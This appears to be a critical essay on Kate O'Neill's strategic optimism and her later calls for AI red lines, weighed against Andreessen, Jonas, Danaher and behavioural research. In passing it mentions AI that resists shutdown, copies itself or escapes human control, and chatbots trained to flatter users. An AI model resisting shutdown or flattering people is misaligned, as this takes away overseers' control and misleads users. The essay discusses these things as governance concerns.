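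O'Neill supported the idea in KO Insights' *UN Calls for AI Red Lines in Global Governance*. She wrote that concerns such as bias and disclosure are important but only "speed bumps", and that "the cliff edge is up ahead". She named autonomous weapons, AI that resists shutdown commands, AI that copies itself, and systems that could take control of critical infrastructure. She added that the models don't really understand their output, but that their resistance still deserves serious study. This seems right, since a program can be hard to switch off even if it understands nothing.

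This reverses the order of her concerns. In 2021 she focused on bias when she discussed AI, and a wrongful arrest is more than a minor setback for the person arrested. She didn't explain the change beyond pointing to research on shutdown resistance and the billions being spent on autonomous weapons.

She also defended precaution, calling it traction rather than a brake. She argued that people must act as if preventive rules can work, because otherwise no later regulation ever will. Taken literally, that last claim is false, since the United States tightened its drug laws in 1962, after thalidomide had injured thousands of babies abroad, and the laws worked. The claim is much more plausible for the dangers on her new list, where there may be no chance to learn from the first disaster.

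O'Neill and the campaign differ over who should enforce the limits. The organisers' press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), argues that national efforts are too fragmented and that only an international agreement can keep AI safe. O'Neill thinks the UN is the place to set ambitious goals, but that member states and regional regulators have to enforce the limits. One such regulator is the European Union, whose AI Act already sets stricter duties for riskier uses. Her version looks more realistic so far, since Guterres was still calling for AI rules at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, less than six months before the campaign's deadline.

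Her next post on the subject, KO Insights' *The Anthropic Test*, applies the idea of red lines to individual organisations. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract reportedly worth about $200 million, and refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic still refused, and the government told agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with it and labelled it a supply-chain risk.

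O'Neill argues that a company should settle its limits before anyone tests them, because people who define their values under pressure end up negotiating them. She tells leaders to name three to five uses of AI they will refuse even if legal and lucrative, and to work out who each use could harm. They should then publish the limits, write them into contracts and products, and rehearse their response to a big customer who objects. This adds a list of things to give up, which strategic optimism lacked in 2021.

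A federal appeals court has since upheld the label by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A court in California had earlier found a parallel label, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation. The appeals majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. O'Neill recommends building red lines into the product where possible, but this ruling suggests that a government customer may hold the ability to do so against the company. She did warn that leaders must decide in advance what consequences they will accept.

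Her August 2026 post deals with the opposite problem, organisations that won't commit to anything. It responds to an essay in which Bill Gates complained that there was no plan for the AI era. According to Fortune (2026), Gates wrote that AI would be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice. This is close to the choice between utopia and dystopia that O'Neill has objected to for years, but she did not challenge it. She asked why nobody had a plan, and answered that leaders keep waiting for evidence that will arrive too late to be useful.

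She takes her remedy from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries agreed to halve their production of these chemicals, known as CFCs, while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole. The treaty let countries tighten the schedule later without sending the whole treaty back to national parliaments. They did so six times, turning the 50% cut into a full phase-out. O'Neill calls this an "adjustment provision" and gives it three parts: a direction, a named procedure for changing the schedule, and a review date, together with the finding that would change people's minds.

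It is probably the best tool in her later writing, because it lets people act on incomplete evidence without pretending to know more than they do. It does need agreement on the direction. O'Neill says that with AI the direction is clear and only the size of the effect is uncertain, but countries that wanted to protect the ozone layer all wanted fewer CFCs, and there is no such agreement about AI. By her own description, Gates was asking the future to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and O'Neill responded with a post titled *AI warnings deserve attention. So do the incentives behind them.*

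In her sample commitment for leaders, by contrast, a company moves the sorting of customer requests to an AI-assisted system over three quarters, and reconsiders if handling time doesn't improve by 15% or if more staff start to leave. Neither condition measures whether customers get the help they need, which is strange given that O'Neill spent her career asking about the customer.

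## How the book was received and where other views differ

*A Future So Bright* has drawn little public criticism, largely because few people outside O'Neill's professional circle have written about it. The self-published book seems to have received no independent professional reviews, including from Kirkus, Publishers Weekly, Library Journal or BookLife. Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers, included a different O'Neill book, *What Matters Next*, on its 2025 list of best management books.

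Much of the available praise for O'Neill's book comes from people her own firm chose to quote. The guide to the book includes three endorsements. Chris Mattmann, a technology chief at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, credits her with a "fresh take" on a polarised subject. Caleb Gardner, who later told her listeners that progress depends less on government than people think, praises her "infectious optimism". Jeanette Bronée, a keynote speaker like O'Neill, writes that the book makes readers rethink their relationship with technology. Publishers leave out unfavourable opinions, so these endorsements are weak evidence of the book's quality.

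Podcast hosts were friendly too. A 2022 episode of Highlights with Erin King, *A Future So Bright with Kate O'Neill*, introduced strategic optimism as exactly what people needed during another wave of COVID. Kimberly Nevala of Pondering AI pressed O'Neill on whether she wanted to have it both ways, but ended by telling her she had converted at least one "self-professed realist".

In January 2026, O'Neill's book had only ten reader ratings on Goodreads, with an average of 4.1 stars: four readers gave it five stars, three gave it four and three gave it three. Only two had written reviews, both in Latvian. Kristaps Auzāns thought the book lacked strategy. Oskars Kaulēns thought O'Neill's view of strategic optimism was itself too optimistic, but he took one idea from the book, that changes fail because people put more energy into explaining why something won't work than why it might.

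The fullest outside account of O'Neill is in *Tech Agnostic* (2024) by Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT. Epstein argues that technology has become a religion in need of reformation, and presents O'Neill, who grew up Catholic and lost her faith in high school, as someone with an alternative. He sees a parallel between the humanist belief that people created religion and her insistence that people create technology. He writes that her business clients suspect some of the technology around them is turning inhumane, but can't see a remedy while they are under pressure to make money. He thinks her approach can be a "lifeline" for them. Epstein's portrait is a sympathetic one by a fellow humanist, and the definition he discusses comes from *Tech Humanist*, so it isn't really a review of *A Future So Bright*.

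The most useful challenges to the book therefore come from people writing about other subjects. They disagree with O'Neill, and with each other, about how much attention the worst outcomes deserve, whether optimism makes people act, and what businesses can do.

### Where should effort go?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, thinks going too slowly is the greater danger. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He argues that AI could prevent many deaths from car crashes and pandemics, so stopping people from building it is "a form of murder". He also objects to the Precautionary Principle, which tells governments to guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. He thinks it prevented a huge supply of clean nuclear energy and would have prevented almost all progress since people first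 used fire.

Andreessen sounds like O'Neill in places. He rejects both utopia and apocalypse, quotes the physicist David Deutsch on a duty to be optimistic because the future is open, and promises readers that "the future is bright". But he also claims that a sixty-year campaign has demoralised society under names including the Sustainable Development Goals, "tech ethics" and "risk management". The goals and risk management are both central to O'Neill's approach, so by his standards she is an opponent.

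He is right that delay can kill. If a new medicine would save a thousand people a year, a thousand people die when it is needlessly delayed for a year. But he leaves out any deaths that speed might cause. Somebody deciding how quickly to release a powerful AI system needs estimates of the deaths from both delay and speed, and the manifesto doesn't give either.

Danaher, a philosopher, defends a much more modest optimism. He concludes that nobody can defend the strong kind because it requires predictions about future technology that nobody can make, a problem he says confident pessimists share. He thinks people can reasonably believe that technology *may* help the good prevail, and that this depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together. He argues that believing they can succeed makes people more likely to do what success requires, so they should cultivate the belief and act on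 it.

Danaher's position is close to O'Neill's and more carefully argued. It gives a reason to try, but it doesn't determine how to divide the effort between improving the good outcome and preventing the bad one. A government could accept all of Danaher's claims and spend its whole technology budget on safety, or almost none of it.

In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas describes an older world in which people ploughed the land and fished the sea without seeming to do lasting harm to either. He thought modern technology had ended that. *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), The Transnational's summary of his main book, explains that its effects accumulate, so nobody can predict their total. Jonas concluded that people have a new duty to act so that the effects of their behaviour are compatible with the permanence of true life on earth, as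 Theis (2019) puts it in *The Ethics of Responsibility*. When the stakes are that high and forecasts conflict, Jonas wanted people to heed the bad forecast first.

Jonas's view of pessimists is also the opposite of O'Neill's. She defines pessimism as accepting the worst, while Jonas thought people predict disaster in order to prevent it. A review in the Claremont Review of Books quotes him as saying that it would be "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists because things turned out less badly than they had feared. A warning that helps prevent a disaster will look exaggerated afterwards. This makes it hard to judge pessimists by their record, but it also gives bad forecasters an excuse.

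Critics have accused Jonas of eco-authoritarianism, the view that only a government with sweeping powers can save the environment. Dinneen (2014) rejects the charge in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. In practice, Jonas's rule of heeding the bad forecast doesn't settle the many decisions that come with two bad forecasts. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal and worsen climate change. The rule works best where one option could bring permanent disaster and the alternative is merely slower or more expensive.

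An example with invented numbers helps to show the disagreement. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 10. Its average value is 8, which is 90% of 10 minus 10% of 10. The planners have time either to raise the gain from 10 to 12 or to halve the risk of failure from 10% to 5%. Now suppose that failure would mean losing 50 instead of 10.

| | If failure costs 10 | If failure costs 50 |
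|---|---|---|
| Average value of the plan | 8 | 4 |
| Added by raising the gain by a fifth | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Added by halving the risk | 1 | 3 |

The planners should raise the gain if failure would mean a loss of 10, in line with O'Neill's emphasis on the best outcome, but reduce the risk if the loss would be 50. The two improvements are equally valuable at a loss of 26. The choice also depends on how likely failure is. If the initial risk were 1%, halving it would add 0.3 even with a loss of 50, while raising the gain would add almost 2.

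Much of the dispute is therefore about facts. Andreessen's advice would make sense if the dangers of AI were small or very unlikely, and O'Neill's advice to focus mostly on the best outcome suits plans that can fail without serious harm. She seems to have recognised this limit later, when she called for red lines on AI that could escape human control.

Relying on averages also makes sense only if the planners can absorb a loss and try again. A company with a hundred small projects can do that, but humanity can't recover from its own extinction, however good the odds looked beforehand. Jonas's case is therefore strongest for risks like engineered pandemics, and much less persuasive for a new booking system.

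### Does optimism make people act?

Another of O'Neill's reasons for focusing on the best outcome is that people rally around positive goals. Danaher's argument depends on a similar claim, that believing in success makes it more likely. He cites studies in which people who idealised their romantic partners tended to have better outcomes, as did patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence how they fared. But patients who are doing well have more reason to feel hopeful, so some of the link may come from good health causing optimism.

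The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has found that some kinds of optimism seem to reduce effort. The 2013 review *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* describes four studies she ran with Heather Kappes. The researchers led some people to fantasise about a future they wanted, and had others question the fantasy, imagine things going badly or think about plain facts. The first group ended up with less energy and made less effort. The researchers measured energy by asking people how energetic they felt and by using physical measures such as blood pressure. They argue that a pleasant fantasy lets people enjoy success in advance, so they feel they have nothing left to do.

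According to *Functional fantasies*, a paper on narcissism that reviews this work, Oettingen and her colleague Doris Mayer found that positive expectations of success went with more effort and better performance, while positive fantasies, or daydreams about success, went with less effort and worse performance. The expectations drew on past experience. Someone who has passed nine exams has good reason to expect to pass the tenth, and probably also knows how to study. The finding therefore offers little support to a leader who hopes to get people to work harder by telling them to be optimistic.

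Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which people picture the future they want and then the obstacles to it. A student might imagine finishing her thesis, then admit that she spends most evenings on her phone. O'Neill's method similarly asks people to picture the best future and then list what could go wrong. Of all the research on optimism, Oettingen's gives this method the most support. It also suggests that listing the obstacles is essential, and that a team that stops after an inspiring workshop about the future may do less than if it had never held one.

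Mental contrasting doesn't make everyone try harder, though. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, from 2021, explains that people commit fully when they expect to succeed, and postpone or abandon the goal when they don't. O'Neill, by contrast, asks in the book whether people would solve humanity's problems better if they behaved "as though—not wondering if—we can". Mental contrasting works partly because people do wonder if they can. Dropping a hopeless goal is sensible for a student with other options, but giving up on climate change would be bad because even partial success prevents a lot of harm.

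The obvious test would be to compare people who plan around a good outcome with people who plan just as carefully around a bad one, but researchers have hardly tried it. *Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change*, another 2021 meta-analysis, found a consistent benefit when people imagined both a good outcome and the process of reaching it. It found only two studies that combined the process with a bad outcome, and neither showed an effect. Two studies are far too few to conclude that planning around a bad outcome fails, or that it works less well than planning around a good one.

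Most of these experiments concern personal goals, whereas O'Neill wants to move organisations and whole societies. Research on climate messages is somewhat closer to her aim. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action, proposed by experts, in 63 countries. According to the accompanying data paper, *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, 258 researchers collected responses between July 2022 and July 2023, and 59,508 of the 83,927 people who signed up were eligible. Earlier studies had mostly looked for correlations among people in rich Western countries, so they couldn't establish what causes people to act, or whether the same things work elsewhere.

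A newer comparison, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not motivate them to change their behaviour. Environmental agencies widely promote footprint calculators, which the oil company British Petroleum first developed and promoted. The result fits O'Neill's complaint that talk of individual responsibility can distract people from what corporations do. It doesn't favour optimism or pessimism, because the size of a footprint is neither a hopeful nor a gloomy message.

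Even if a hopeful message clearly did better in a test like this, the result would be limited support for strategic optimism, because reading a message takes minutes and O'Neill asks leaders to make a plan and stick to it for years. People also behave differently when success depends on others. A student who is confident of passing an exam still has to study, but someone who believes the rest of the world will cut its emissions can leave the work to others. For collective problems, the useful belief is probably that one's own contribution will matter, which is narrower than the belief that things can turn out well.

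### Can business deliver it?

The book's readers mostly run organisations, so much of its argument depends on whether companies can bring about the future O'Neill wants. In *The Economy Is People*, an excerpt from the book, she describes how the pandemic changed her view of the economy. She had thought of it as an abstraction about money, but came to see it as a system of tools people use to provide for themselves, and decided that it made no sense to measure a health crisis in dollars. If her readers are going to support capitalism, she writes, it "must be about solving people's problems" in line with a focused business objective.

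O'Neill uses "must" to say what capitalism should do, and a company that makes money in some other way can ignore her. On Pondering AI, she gave such companies a reason to listen, saying that understanding people's problems and helping to solve them "leads right into profit". She thought that putting profit first got the priorities backwards.

Solving human problems often does lead to profit. People pay for things that help them, and a company that understands its customers should do better than one that doesn't. But the claim fails when the people with the problem have no money, as with many diseases of the very poor. A leader who reads it may also easily conclude that a profitable company must be solving human problems, which is false, since cigarettes have been extremely profitable.

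O'Neill herself gave a good example of the problem when she told Keen On in 2026 that AI companies "profit when you think the chatbot cares". People naturally look for an inner life in whatever talks to them, and the more they believe a chatbot understands them, the more they use it. She also acknowledged that most business leaders do not habitually align their aims with human outcomes, although she thinks they could learn to.

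The chatbot example is also a problem for O'Neill's alternative to profit. She told Pondering AI that profit doesn't show whether a company delighted its customers or whether they would choose to come back. But a chatbot that flatters people may pass that test by delighting them and bringing them back every evening, while making them lonelier or worse informed.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, argue that developers choose to train models that please users with flattery and an appearance of competence. In their hypothetical example, an AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The technology would be the same either way, and market incentives would decide how it was used.

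O'Neill would probably tell the managers to choose the extra time. Schneier and Sanders want to change the incentives, so that good outcomes depend less on finding managers who will listen. They would make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, tax their profits adequately, enforce antitrust law strongly and give corporations duties beyond their majority shareholders. They cite Apertus, an AI model that Swiss public institutions built with public computers and hydropower, as evidence that AI can be developed without the pursuit of private profit. Like Andreessen, they don't want to slow AI down, but they disagree with him about almost everything else.

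Andreessen sees much less need for reform. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to society. If that is roughly right, it is strong evidence against the view that innovation mainly enriches innovators. But it is an average, and a regulator can't use it to decide whether a particular product does more harm than good. Fortune (2023) noted that Andreessen describes markets and innovation as an endless upward spiral without mentioning centuries of market crashes.

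Danaher takes a position between them. He accepts that profit and human flourishing roughly go together, but points out that markets select ideas for profit rather than for flourishing itself. He makes the same point about democracies, which select what the majority prefers. This matters for O'Neill because she also relies on collective action and political will, and voters can want cheap petrol just as oil companies want to sell it.

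Her claims about profit and politics are compatible if companies solve the problems that are profitable to solve and governments deal with the rest. In practice, they encourage readers to do different things. A cement maker that could save money by cutting its emissions needs only competent management to do so, but if cutting them would lose money, it needs a carbon price or a rule that also binds its competitors. Its chief executive could lobby for that rule, which would probably do more for the climate than a planning workshop. But many companies lobby against such rules, and an executive who believes that profit follows from doing good has little reason to ask for one.
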